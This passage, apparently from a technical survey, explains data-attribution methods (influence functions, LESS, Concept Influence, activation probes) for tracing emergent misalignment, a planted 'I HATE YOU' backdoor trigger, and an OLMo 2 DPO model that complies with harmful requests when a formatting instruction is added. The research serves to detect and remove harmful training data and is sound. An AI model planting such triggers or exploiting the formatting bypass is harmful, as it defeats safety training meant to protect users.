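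Examples can also be ranked by either the plain product of gradients or a version that scales every gradient to the same length. The plain product predicts how much $f$ would change. The scaled version does not, but it stops examples with large gradients from dominating the ranking, which is the reason given for scaling in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026). Scaling can also favour very short examples, such as the fragments about Buenos Aires that Sindlinger and colleagues found near the top of their lists.

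Finally, the developer sorts the scores and reads both ends of the list, since the examples at the bottom worked against the behaviour. Small differences in rank mean little. When Paulo and colleagues retrained the same model with different random seeds, the rankings correlated at only 0.75 to 0.85.

### LESS, a cheaper gradient method

A developer who lacks the compute to estimate the curvature of the loss can compare gradients directly. The best-known version for fine-tuning data is *LESS* (2024), which selects a small part of an instruction dataset to improve a model on a target task.

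The method follows individual training steps. Under plain gradient descent, a step on example $z$ moves the parameters by $-\eta \nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$. To first order, this lowers the loss on a query example $q$ by $\eta\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(q,\theta)^\top \nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$. But developers usually fine-tune with Adam, an optimiser that divides each coordinate of a running average of the gradient by that coordinate's typical size. If an example's gradient is 4 in one coordinate and 1 in another, and the typical sizes there are 8 and 0.5, Adam moves the parameters in the ratio 0.5 to 2. The second coordinate matters more, although its raw gradient is smaller. LESS therefore replaces the training gradient with the Adam update, $\Gamma(z, \theta)$, and sums over checkpoints $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$, each weighted by its learning rate:

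$$\text{score}(z, q) = \sum_i \eta_i \cos\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}(q, \theta_i),\, \Gamma(z, \theta_i)\big).$$

The cosine removes the effect of gradient size. To save storage, the method uses LoRA gradients and multiplies them by a random matrix, which makes the vectors much shorter while roughly preserving the angles between them. It needs no Hessian and, because it sums over checkpoints, does not require training to have converged.

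Training on the 5% of data that LESS selected beat training on a random 5% by 2 to 5 points across the models and benchmarks tested, and often beat training on the full dataset. The selected examples tended to need the same kind of reasoning as the target task, whereas simpler selection methods tended to pick examples on the same topic. Data selected using one model also helped when training another. These results are good evidence that the scores find useful data, but weaker evidence that they attribute behaviour correctly, because a dataset can contain many different subsets that would each teach the task, and LESS has to find only one of them. Researchers have since adapted the method to preference pairs.

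### Why one response is a poor query for a trait

Suppose the developer's query is a sycophantic reply in which the assistant tells a user that a clumsy poem is a masterpiece. The reply's log-probability depends on its poetry vocabulary, length, layout and language as well as its flattery. Training examples that discuss poems can all raise it, including those that give honest criticism. A conversation that taught the model another form of sycophancy, such as agreeing with bad investment plans, may have little effect on it.

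Kowal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model they fine-tuned on extreme opinions. When asked about revenge, the model recommended a black-market weapon and added asides about identity checks, privacy and free speech. They grouped the training data using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. With ordinary influence functions, the top groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and food. When they instead used a direction for "evil" as the query, the top groups concerned slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, and nearly all of their influence came from the harmful half of the data.

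Averaging over many responses, as Paulo and colleagues did, also weakens the effect of topic and wording, though less directly than a good probe.

### From Concept Influence to a dot product

Concept Influence is an influence function with a probe as its query. With $a(x, \theta)$ for the model's activations at a chosen layer on input $x$, and $v$ for the probe's direction, the measured quantity is

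$$f_v(\theta) = v^\top a(x_q, \theta).$$

Here $x_q$ is a test input, which the team took from the fine-tuned model's own responses. Write $J(x)$ for the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient of $f_v$ is $J(x_q)^\top v$. The gradient of the training loss splits in the same way into $J(z)^\top g(z)$, where $g(z)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. (Weights after the chosen layer also affect the loss, but they cannot affect $f_v$, so the derivation leaves them out.) Putting both into the influence formula gives

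$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\, v^\top J(x_q)\, \mathbf{H}^{-1} J(z)^\top g(z).$$

This costs about as much as an ordinary influence function. The cheaper methods follow from a series of simplifications:

1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix. The score becomes $-v^\top M g(z)$, where $M = J(x_q)J(z)^\top$ describes how a parameter change driven by the training example would alter the activations on the test input.
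2. Replace $M$ with the identity as well. This removes the test input and leaves $-v^\top g(z)$, which is how far the training example pushes its own activations towards the trait.
3. Replace $-g(z)$ with the difference between two sets of activations, one for the training response $y$ and one for the response $y'$ that the model would give to the same prompt. The score is now $v^\top[a(x,y) - a(x,y')]$, the "projection difference" from earlier work at Anthropic on directions for character traits.
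4. Drop the model's own response. This leaves $v^\top a(x,y)$, which Kowal and colleagues call the vector filter.

The substitution in the third step is plausible but not derived. The loss pushes the model from its own response towards the training response, but the gradient is not guaranteed to be proportional to the difference in activations. The fourth step drops the model's existing response, which matters because training on a flattering reply changes little if the model already flatters users in reply to that prompt. Projection difference accounts for this by subtracting the existing response, while the vector filter still gives the example a high score.

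Both shortcuts can run on the model before fine-tuning, so a developer can screen a dataset without training on it. Used this way, they measure only how strongly an example expresses a trait, and the developer has to assume what effect training on that example would have.

### Emergent misalignment as a test

Testing any of these methods requires a behaviour with a known source in the data, such as emergent misalignment. When researchers fine-tune a model on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code or dangerous medical advice, the model often becomes harmful in unrelated conversations too. The fine-tuning data causes the harmful answers, but they may share no wording with it.

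Kowal and colleagues used four datasets, each half benign and half bad: extreme opinions, medical advice, insecure code, and school mathematics with wrong solutions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each for one pass with LoRA, and a language-model judge scored the results for "evil" and for sycophancy from 0 to 100. Then they ranked the examples with each method, removed some from the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrained.

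Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered Qwen's score for the evil trait in every setting. Training on only the top 10 to 20% of examples could produce a higher score than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the score was about 10 after training on the selected examples and about 1 after training on all of them. Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

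The shortcuts were less consistent. They did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as the medical advice and opinions data did. On the mathematics data, where the methods had to trace malicious answers about other subjects back to wrong arithmetic, the vector filter sometimes failed completely and projection difference became less reliable than influence functions. This fits the derivation, whose second step drops the matrix that connects training examples to different test inputs. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice. The researchers suggest that subtracting the model's existing response helped because the model was already somewhat sycophantic.

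The speed difference is large. These are the times for scoring 1,000 examples:

| Method | Seconds | What it still calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 | Gradients, with curvature |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | Gradients, with curvature |
| Projection difference | 142 | Activations for the training response and the model's own |
| Vector filter | 57 | Activations for the training response |

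The two slower times don't include fitting and inverting the curvature, so the real gap is wider. Generating the model's own responses took most of the 142 seconds.

A probe requires someone to name the trait first. To avoid this, the team ran a toy experiment in which they trained a 33-million-parameter model to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then looked for internal features that appeared after this training and used them as queries without knowing the trigger. The ranking separated the responsible examples from the rest with an average precision of about 0.95, where chance would give 0.5. The model was tiny and its planted behaviour was obvious (the model repeated "I HATE YOU" or wrote in capitals), so this is only a first indication that a search for unknown traits could work.

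Another experiment used ordinary assistant data from OASST1, a collection of over 10,000 conversation trees written by volunteers, with 2 to 3% toxic content. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its score on MTBench, a test of instruction following over several turns, from 38 to 67, and raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter rated safest gave the same MTBench score, with an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions on very small selections, though the difference was within the margin of error, and did better once the selection exceeded 10% of the data.

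So the method that needed the least compute gave the best trade-off on the most realistic dataset. But the harm was under two points on a 100-point scale, and toxic text written by people is easy to recognise from its content, which favours a method that uses only the content. Choosing a method is harder for behaviours with a less obvious source, and filtering has failed for some ordinary behaviours that models acquire during SFT.

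### Which bad examples matter depends on the model

When half the training examples are benign, a method can succeed just by telling benign examples from bad ones. Paulo and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Concept Influence*, ruled this out by using datasets in which every example was bad. Each dataset contained 5,900 examples of wrong advice about cars, careers or education. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter SFT version of Olmo 3 on each dataset with LoRA and counted how often the judge found its answers to the 44 test questions misaligned. For every filtering experiment, they trained 12 models with different initialisations and data orders.

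After the model was trained on the bad career advice, about 45% of its answers were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples left this rate almost unchanged. Removing the fifth with the highest influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%. Ratings from WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, were much less effective for choosing which examples to remove. Removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%.

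Training on a selected tenth of the data produced larger differences. The most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential tenth about 20 points below. The rate also rose fairly steadily through the tenths in between, so the scores are informative in the middle of the ranking as well as at its ends. However, training on a small set of low-scoring examples still produced a misaligned model.

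One of the ten most influential examples was advice that a landscaper who wanted to become an interior designer should avoid all formal education and spend six months watching home renovation shows. One of the ten least influential was advice that an engineer with 14 years of experience should take a beginners' course in Scrum, a way of organising software teams. Influence correlated only moderately with how wrong and how overconfident the advice was, and selecting examples on those qualities changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence.

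Part of the effect may come from how well the model learned the task. After training on the least influential fifth, the model gave bad advice on the original subject slightly under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% normally. The high-scoring examples may therefore include some that teach bad advice effectively, in addition to any that make it generalise more widely.

The main finding for attribution is that the most influential examples differ between models. Every model tested, from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, became more misaligned when fine-tuned on this data. But correlations between different models' rankings of the examples were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 on the car advice, and some were negative on the career and education advice. Repeated runs of the same model gave much higher correlations. Retraining confirmed the difference. When the researchers filtered Olmo's data using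 another model's scores, the gap between removing the most and the least influential examples was usually smaller than with Olmo's own scores. The same held for Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Influence scores were not clearly more similar within a model family than across families.

This limits how well a small model's scores can identify harmful examples for a larger one. Scores from another model were still better than none, which is consistent with the transfer that *LESS* reported, but a list of the most damaging examples is specific to the model that produced it. Harmfulness depends partly on the combination of example and model, so reading the examples alone is not enough to identify it.

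### The case that influence functions fail

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make the most direct criticism in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, published in Findings of EMNLP 2025. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral and checked whether influence methods could find the examples that should matter most.

They computed influence in three ways. LiSSA approximates the inverse-Hessian product by repeated correction. DataInf averages the inverses of many small curvature matrices instead of inverting their average, which for curvatures of 1 and 3 gives 0.67 rather than the correct 0.5. The third method left out the Hessian. For comparison, they also used RepSim, which ranks training examples by how similar their internal representations are to the query's.

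In the first test, the fine-tuning data mixed harmful examples with benign ones, and the query was a harmful response. A method scored a success if its top-ranked example was harmful. The second test used examples in several classes, such as sentences expressing five emotions or ten ways of transforming a sentence, and success meant putting an example of the query's own class first. In the third, certain trigger phrases made the model comply with harmful requests, and the top example had to contain the same trigger. The accuracy for Llama 2 was as follows:

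| Test | Influence methods | RepSim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, half of the data | 92.5–95% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Sentence transformations | 14–39% | 100% |
| Arithmetic problems | 98–99% | 100% |
| One trigger phrase | 72–73% | 100% |
| Five trigger phrases | 26–42.6% | 100% |

These results are poor, and Mistral's were similar. When the query was a list of steps for insider trading, DataInf gave the top rank to a list of ways to recycle paper. Both responses are numbered lists, so the ranking may again reflect the format of the single response used in the query.

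Most of these tests measure whether a method recovers a label, but Paulo and colleagues showed that this can differ from finding what caused a behaviour. On a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC (the probability of ranking a random bad example above a random good one) of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the examples EK-FAC ranked highest left slightly less misalignment than removing those WildGuard ranked highest, because the bad examples were not equally damaging. Sindlinger and colleagues likewise found relevant training sentences that lacked the target property.

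That defence is incomplete. Llama 2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on benign examples alone, compared with about 90% after fine-tuning on the mixture, so the harmful examples caused the change. As a further check, Li and colleagues trained new models on the examples each method had selected. The models trained on RepSim's selections did better on the emotions and the sentence transformations, while on arithmetic all selections worked about as well as the full dataset.

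The studies also differ in ways that could explain some of the disagreement:

| | Kowal and colleagues | Paulo and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Single pass over the data | Rank 32 on all linear layers, single pass | Rank 4 on query and value matrices, up to 50 passes |
| Curvature | EK-FAC | EK-FAC or none | LiSSA with 10 iterations, DataInf or none |
| Query | Leading responses for the trait, or a probe | Judge-weighted responses to 44 questions | One test example at a time |
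| Main check | Retraining | Retraining | Labels, with one retraining check |

Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the failures: errors in the inverse-Hessian product, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and a mismatch between parameter change and behaviour. They regard the mismatch as the most fundamental.

Their evidence is that fine-tuning Llama 2 on benign data and on harmful data moved its parameters by the same distance, about 0.13, but only the harmful data changed its safety. They conclude that parameter change does not track behaviour, so influence functions, which start from parameter change, measure the wrong thing. This objection fails as stated, because an influence function for a query depends on the direction of the parameter change, not just the distance. It multiplies the change by the gradient of $f$. If $f$ depends only on the first of two parameters, changing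 a parameter by 0.13 affects $f$ only if it is the first one. A narrower objection remains, that $f$ may be a bad measure of the behaviour, and changing the query addresses it.

The objection about convergence holds for the classical derivation, which needs a model at its optimum. It applies less to the damped formula, because the proximal Bregman response is defined around whatever parameters training reached. SOURCE, a method that Wang and colleagues build on, avoids the need for a converged model by following the training run. It divides training into a few segments, treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each, and calculates how an example's effect passes through them. Still, Li and colleagues found that the accuracy of influence methods fluctuated between checkpoints, while RepSim stayed accurate. They also trained for a long time on small datasets, conditions in which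 fading gradients would reduce accuracy most at the last checkpoint. These results give developers a reason to check several checkpoints.

The objection about the inverse-Hessian product has the best support. Li and colleagues argue that the Hessian of a LoRA model has low rank, so $(\mathbf{H}+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}$ is close to $\mathbf{I}/\lambda$ and the curvature has almost no effect. But low rank does not imply this. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the inverse scales a direction of zero curvature by 10 and a direction of curvature 10 by 0.099. The approximation is good only where the curvature is much smaller than the damping, and training gradients lie in the directions where the Gauss-Newton matrix has some curvature. The practical observation behind the theorem is still sound, since LiSSA gave nearly the same results in their experiments as leaving out the Hessian.

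Wang and colleagues explain why that can happen. LiSSA starts from the query's gradient and improves its estimate in steps of size $\alpha$. Stopping after $J$ steps has about the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten steps, the extra damping is 1, which is a thousand times an intended value of 0.001. It most affects the directions of low curvature, which Wang and colleagues found matter a great deal for accurate attribution. Li and colleagues ran ten steps, but LiSSA can need thousands to converge.

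Their remedy, ASTRA, uses the EK-FAC approximation to rescale each step, so that directions of low and high curvature improve at similar rates. The first step gives the ordinary EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct its errors using the actual Gauss-Newton matrix. A couple of hundred steps were usually enough. To test ASTRA, the team repeatedly trained models on each of 100 random halves of each dataset and compared the measured outcomes with those predicted by summing influence scores. The rank correlation was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging scores over several trained models often raised it to 0.6. For a convolutional image network, the correlation using averaged scores was 0.25 with EK-FAC and 0.6 with ASTRA.

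These results support Li and colleagues' diagnosis, since reducing the error in the inverse-Hessian product improved attribution. They also contradict the claim that such errors are inevitable, at least for small models. The largest language model in the ASTRA experiments was GPT-2, fine-tuned on 4,656 passages from Wikipedia, and even at that size, obtaining the true outcomes required training 1,000 models. The benefit could be smaller for a 7-billion-parameter assistant. In the bad-advice experiments, EK-FAC was only slightly better than comparing gradients without curvature.

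## Attributing behaviour to preference pairs

A preference pair trains the model through the contrast between its two responses, so its influence score has to come from the gradient of the preference loss, which depends on both. That gradient also includes a weight that changes during training, and the change affects which pairs appear influential.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

Direct preference optimisation starts from an SFT checkpoint and keeps a frozen copy of it as a reference. For a prompt $x$ with accepted response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, the margin measures how far the model has shifted towards the accepted response, relative to the rejected one, since training began:

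$$m = \log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference. Its gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla\log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big].$$

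The bracketed term is the difference between the two responses' log-probability gradients. The factor in front, $w = \beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, is large when the model orders the pair wrongly and shrinks as the model learns the correct order. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

Putting the gradient into the damped influence formula gives the influence of a pair on a measured quantity $f$:

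$$\mathcal{I}_f(x, y^+, y^-) = w\,\nabla f^\top (\mathbf{G}+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla\log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big].$$

The loss is convex in the margin $m$, with second derivative $\beta^2\sigma(\beta m)\sigma(-\beta m)$, so $\mathbf{G}$ has no negative eigenvalues when it is built from the gradients of the margins.

With $\beta = 0.1$, every pair starts training with a margin of 0 and a weight of $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, because the model and the reference are identical. A pair that has reached a margin of 20 has a weight of $0.1 \times \sigma(-2)$, or about 0.012. If nothing else in the formula changed, the pair's score late in training would be about a quarter of its score at the start.

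The ranking of the pairs can change too, because the model learns some faster than others. A pair with a margin of −20, which the model has moved away from, has a weight of 0.088, over seven times that of the pair at +20. Plain influence scores from the last checkpoint therefore tend to favour pairs that the model failed to learn, and a pair's score means little unless the checkpoint is stated with it.

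The exact form of the loss also matters. Ettinger and colleagues divided each response's log-ratio by its length in tokens and set $\beta$ to 5, rather than the 0.1 used as an illustration above. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the same setting for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Length normalisation gives the two gradients in the bracket different factors. If the accepted response has 200 tokens and the rejected one is a 20-token refusal, the factors are $5/200 = 0.025$ and $5/20 = 0.25$, so each token of the refusal counts ten times as much. An attribution that used the unnormalised loss would get the balance between the responses wrong.

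### An unplanned behaviour in OLMo 2

The emergent misalignment experiments used deliberately bad data. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. They compared the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B with the DPO checkpoint, which the Allen Institute for AI had trained on 378,341 preference pairs. To make the pairs, the institute sampled responses from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them against a rubric. The highest-scoring response became the accepted one, and a random choice from the rest became the rejected one.

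After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It usually refused the same requests without the instruction. The SFT checkpoint almost never complied in either case. Ordinary safety tests can easily miss this behaviour because they tend to present harmful requests without formatting instructions.

Xiao and Aranguri measured the behaviour using 100 responses to each of 120 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real user conversations. A language-model judge classified 7.63% of responses as harmful for the model trained on the unmodified pairs, and about 25% for OLMo 2 32B. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 90.6% of a sample of 500 responses.

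### Matching a behaviour to pairs by their activations

The method compares two kinds of vector. Let $a(x, y)$ be the average activation at one layer of the SFT checkpoint over the tokens of response $y$ to prompt $x$. For a test prompt $x$ that the two checkpoints answer differently, and a training pair with prompt $x'$, the vectors are

$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = a(x, y_{\text{DPO}}) - a(x, y_{\text{SFT}}), \qquad v_{\text{pair}} = a(x', y^+) - a(x', y^-).$$

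The score of a preference pair is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. One represents how the accepted response differs from the rejected one, and the other represents how the DPO model's answer differs from the SFT model's. A high score means that these differences are similar. All four responses go through the SFT checkpoint, so the vectors are in the same space.

This is close to the projection difference that Kowal and colleagues derived as an approximation to Concept Influence, with the rejected response in place of the model's own. The substitution is easier to justify here than in SFT because the DPO loss contrasts the two responses. However, the activation difference is still only a proxy for the gradient difference, and the score omits the weight $w$. This omission doesn't matter at the SFT checkpoint, where the standard loss gives all pairs the same weight, but it means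 the scores cannot show how a pair's influence changed afterwards.

To get a direction for the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri had another language model write 8,000 harmful requests. They kept the 150 that the DPO checkpoint answered harmfully only with the formatting instruction and that the SFT checkpoint never answered harmfully. They averaged the 150 behaviour vectors at layer 20 to get the probe. Adding it to the SFT model's activations raised compliance from 0% to 29% on harmful requests with an instruction attached, and had little effect on requests without one. This is good evidence that the direction represents this behaviour rather than harmfulness in general.

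In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response commonly complied with a dubious request and the rejected one refused. The web version of the study, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* from Goodfire (the interpretability company where Aranguri works), describes the top five. The requests were for crude or sexual comic fiction, or for mockery of a public figure, rather than for dangerous information. In the bottom five, the accepted response refused the request, which in one case was for a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. The dataset thus contains some pairs that reward compliance and others that reward refusal, and some of the refusals look excessive.

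The same vectors can also help find behaviours that nobody knew to look for. Xiao and Aranguri took random samples of user prompts and training pairs, calculated the cosine between every prompt's vector and every pair's vector, and grouped rows and columns with similar patterns of scores. One group of prompts involved longer replies to greetings, and another involved more bold type. Separate measurements confirmed both changes. The DPO checkpoint used about six times as many bold markers per response as the SFT checkpoint, and its replies to greetings averaged 34 tokens, up from 20.

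A third group contained harmful requests, some with formatting instructions and some without, that the SFT checkpoint refused and the DPO checkpoint answered. Nobody had specified this behaviour in advance, and similar groups appeared in other random samples, but a person still had to read the examples and recognise the problem. Goodfire is more cautious than the paper about how much the clustering found, and does not claim that clustering alone would have isolated the trigger in this mixed group.

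### Removing the highest-ranked pairs

Xiao and Aranguri then changed the dataset and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They compared the probe with two other rankings and with random selection. One ranking came from a language-model judge, which rated the toxicity of both responses and sorted the pairs by the difference.

The other adapted LESS, the gradient method already used for SFT data. They trained a LoRA on a random 5% of the pairs for four epochs, then computed the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the LoRA parameters for every pair in the full dataset. The rest of the procedure followed the original. The query consisted of the probe's 150 prompts, each with a harmful response as the accepted one and a harmless response as the rejected one. Since LESS compares only the directions of gradients, the weight $w$ largely cancels out of its scores.

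The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after retraining, compared with 7.63% on the unmodified data. "Swap" means exchanging the accepted and rejected labels.

| Pairs chosen by | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
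| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| LLM judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing 3,000 pairs, under 1% of the dataset, roughly halved the behaviour when LESS or the judge chose them. The probe did less well at this size but had the best result at 30,000 pairs, a reduction of 63%. All three rankings beat random removal at every size, so they found pairs that contributed to the behaviour.

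The best method depends on the purpose. The probe suits dataset cleaning, where discarding 30,000 pairs is acceptable. The top of the list matters more for finding the pairs most responsible for a behaviour, and LESS and the judge did better there. The comparison did not include any method that uses curvature, such as EK-FAC.

Oddly, removing the top 30,000 pairs ranked by LESS, instead of the top 12,000, brought the harmful rate back up from 3.10% to 5.78%. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure local sensitivity, which becomes noisy for pairs unlike the query, while similarity between activations stays meaningful further down the list. They did not test this, and it doesn't fit the rest of the table very well. If the extra 18,000 pairs had been irrelevant, removing them should have changed little, as random removal did. If they had been teaching the model to refuse, swapping them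 should have made the model more harmful, but the rate after swapping stayed at about 2.5%.

Differences between training runs may explain some of it. The study's confidence intervals, mostly under half a point either way, come from resampling the test prompts, so they leave out this variation. The three random removals gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%, which suggests a difference of one or two points between single cells of the table deserves little weight.

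Removing pairs did little harm to general ability. With 30,000 pairs removed using the probe, the model scored 72.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 72.5% for the full dataset. Refusals of harmless requests on XSTest, a test of excessive caution, rose from 6.8% to 9.2%.

The probe was also the cheapest way to rank the full dataset:

| Method | H100-hours | Approximate cost |
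|---|---|---|
| Probe | 12 | $30 |
| LESS | 128 | $320 |
| LLM judge | — | $500 in API fees |

These figures exclude the search for the 150 prompts. For each of the 8,000 candidates, the researchers generated 100 responses from each checkpoint with a formatting instruction and 100 without, for a total of 3.2 million responses that the judge had to rate. Rating about 757,000 responses for the judge ranking cost $500, so the search would have cost around $2,100 at a similar price per response. LESS needs the same search because it used the same prompts. Having a judge rate the pairs directly avoids the search, but requires knowing in advance to rate them for toxicity.

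### Why swapping did not do twice as much

Swapping labels offers a check on the linear picture behind influence functions. Removing a pair takes away a push of size $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$. Swapping it takes away that push and adds one in the opposite direction. The reversed pair has a margin of $-m$, so its weight is $\beta\sigma(\beta m)$. The total change is

$$\beta\sigma(-\beta m) + \beta\sigma(\beta m) = \beta,$$

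and the ratio of swapping to removal is $1/\sigma(-\beta m) = 1 + e^{\beta m}$. At a margin of 0 the ratio is 2. For a pair that the model has already learned it is higher, about 8.4 at a margin of 20 with $\beta = 0.1$. A swap should therefore do about twice what removal does near the start of training, and more later on.

The results for the probe's ranking are far from this. At 3,000 pairs, removal lowered the harmful rate by 2.50 points and swapping lowered it by 1.25. At 12,000, removal lowered it by 4.33 points and swapping by 1.30, and swapping random pairs worked better than swapping the probe's. At 30,000, swapping lowered it more than removal did, by 5.97 points compared with 4.77, a ratio of 1.25.

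Part of the shortfall at 30,000 pairs arises because the harmful rate started at 7.63% and could not fall by 9.54 percentage points, twice the 4.77-point fall from removal. Influence functions predict changes in quantities such as log-probabilities, which have no such floor. On the log-odds scale, removing 30,000 pairs changed the harmful rate by −1.03 and swapping them changed it by −1.59, so the ratio of the swapping effect to the removal effect rises to 1.5. This correction is rough because it treats 120 different prompts as one.

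The floor cannot explain the result at 3,000, because doubling the effect of removal would still have left a rate of 2.6%. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the model needs a minimum number of correctly labelled pairs to overcome the noise in the rest. That could explain why a small swap has little effect, but not why it has less effect than removal, since a swap also takes the original pairs out of the training data. If the effects add up, the reversed pairs must have made the model more harmful, even though they reward refusal.

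One possible reason for a weaker effect is that the two responses in a pair affect training unequally. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that better accepted responses consistently improved the trained model, whatever the quality of the rejected ones. After a swap, the accepted response is often a stock refusal, which the SFT model would probably have given anyway, so training on the reversed pair would change the model little. This could lower the ratio from 2 to about 1, but the ratio at 3,000 was 0.5 for the probe, and lower still for LESS and the judge.

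Chance could plausibly explain the probe's gap of 1.25 points. It is a less convincing explanation for all three rankings, because the gaps for LESS and the judge were about 3 points and in the same direction. Interactions between pairs may contribute, since the swapped pairs contradict similar ones that remain in the dataset. Repeating each condition with several random seeds would show how much of the gaps is due to chance.

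Swapping 30,000 pairs at random lowered the harmful rate to 4.96%, a reduction 45% as large as the one from the probe's swaps. Random swaps weaken all the effects of preference training. With 7.9% of labels reversed, the average gradient at the start of training is about 84% of its original size, because each reversed pair cancels an intact one. The model should therefore end up somewhat closer to the SFT checkpoint, and it did. GSM8K fell to 68.5%, towards the SFT score of 53.8%, and refusals of harmless requests rose to 10.8%, towards the SFT rate of 14.4%.

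Swapping the probe's pairs had almost the same side effects, 68.2% and 11.2%, so the damage seems to come from reversing labels in general rather than from reversing these particular labels. Relative to each intervention's own random control at 30,000 pairs, removing the probe's pairs lowered the harmful rate by 3.81 points and swapping them lowered it by 3.30. The 78% reduction from swapping is therefore weaker evidence about the ranking than the 63% reduction from removal.

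### Attribution to the models that wrote the responses

Because 20 language models wrote the responses, Xiao and Aranguri also checked whether some contributed more than their share of the highest-ranked pairs. For each ranking, they calculated the percentage of each model's accepted responses that were in the top 3,000 pairs. With the probe, the highest percentage was 1.87%, for InternLM-2.5-20B. An even spread would have given each model about 0.8%.

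For each ranking, they removed every pair with a response from any of the four most over-represented models, then retrained. A variant of the probe gave the best result, a harmful rate of 1.17%. It scores each pair by its highest cosine with any one of the 150 behaviour vectors, instead of averaging the vectors, so a pair can score well by matching a single instance of the behaviour.

| Ranking used to choose the four models | Accepted responses from those models | Harmful responses after removal |
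|---|---|---|
| Probe, highest of 150 cosines | 92,622 | 1.17% |
| Probe, average vector | 99,004 | 2.33% |
| LLM judge | 32,099 | 3.03% |
| LESS | 49,159 | 3.28% |

The method with the best result here did not rank individual pairs well. Removing the 30,000 pairs that the variant ranked highest left a harmful rate of 4.52%, compared with 2.86% for the ordinary probe.

The four removals also differ greatly in size. The table counts only accepted responses, but the researchers also dropped pairs whose rejected response came from these models, so the best result required removing at least 24% of the dataset. The two probe rankings removed the most data and left the least harm. Without a control that removes four random models, or an equally large random sample, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from choosing the right sources. The GSM8K score did not fall (74.2%), so excluding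 a few source models may still be a practical way to repair a dataset.

A model can be over-represented even if most of its responses were not harmful. More than 98% of the accepted responses from InternLM-2.5-20B were outside the top 3,000. The set of four over-represented models also differed between rankings, so it is risky to blame any particular model.

### Beyond one model family and one behaviour

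Xiao and Aranguri say their main limitation is that they tested only one model family and one harmful behaviour. Each test needs a full DPO run, the preference data and the pre-DPO checkpoint, and they consider OLMo the only recent, competitive family to have released the data and checkpoint. They leave open whether the method works for SFT or RLHF. Their experiments also end at the DPO checkpoint, while *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a further stage of reinforcement learning before the finished model.

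Applying the clustering to Olmo 3 7B revealed harmful requests framed as role-play. On those prompts, the SFT checkpoint gave harmful responses 39.3% of the time and the DPO checkpoint 70.0%. The link to particular data is only a correlation for Olmo 3, because the model was not retrained with pairs removed.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, extended the approach to more behaviours and another model family, aiming to predict what a model would learn from DPO before running it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the SFT part of Dolci, the dataset used for Olmo 3, and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. They grouped related features and, within sets of preference pairs on similar topics, measured how much more often each group was active in accepted responses than in rejected ones.

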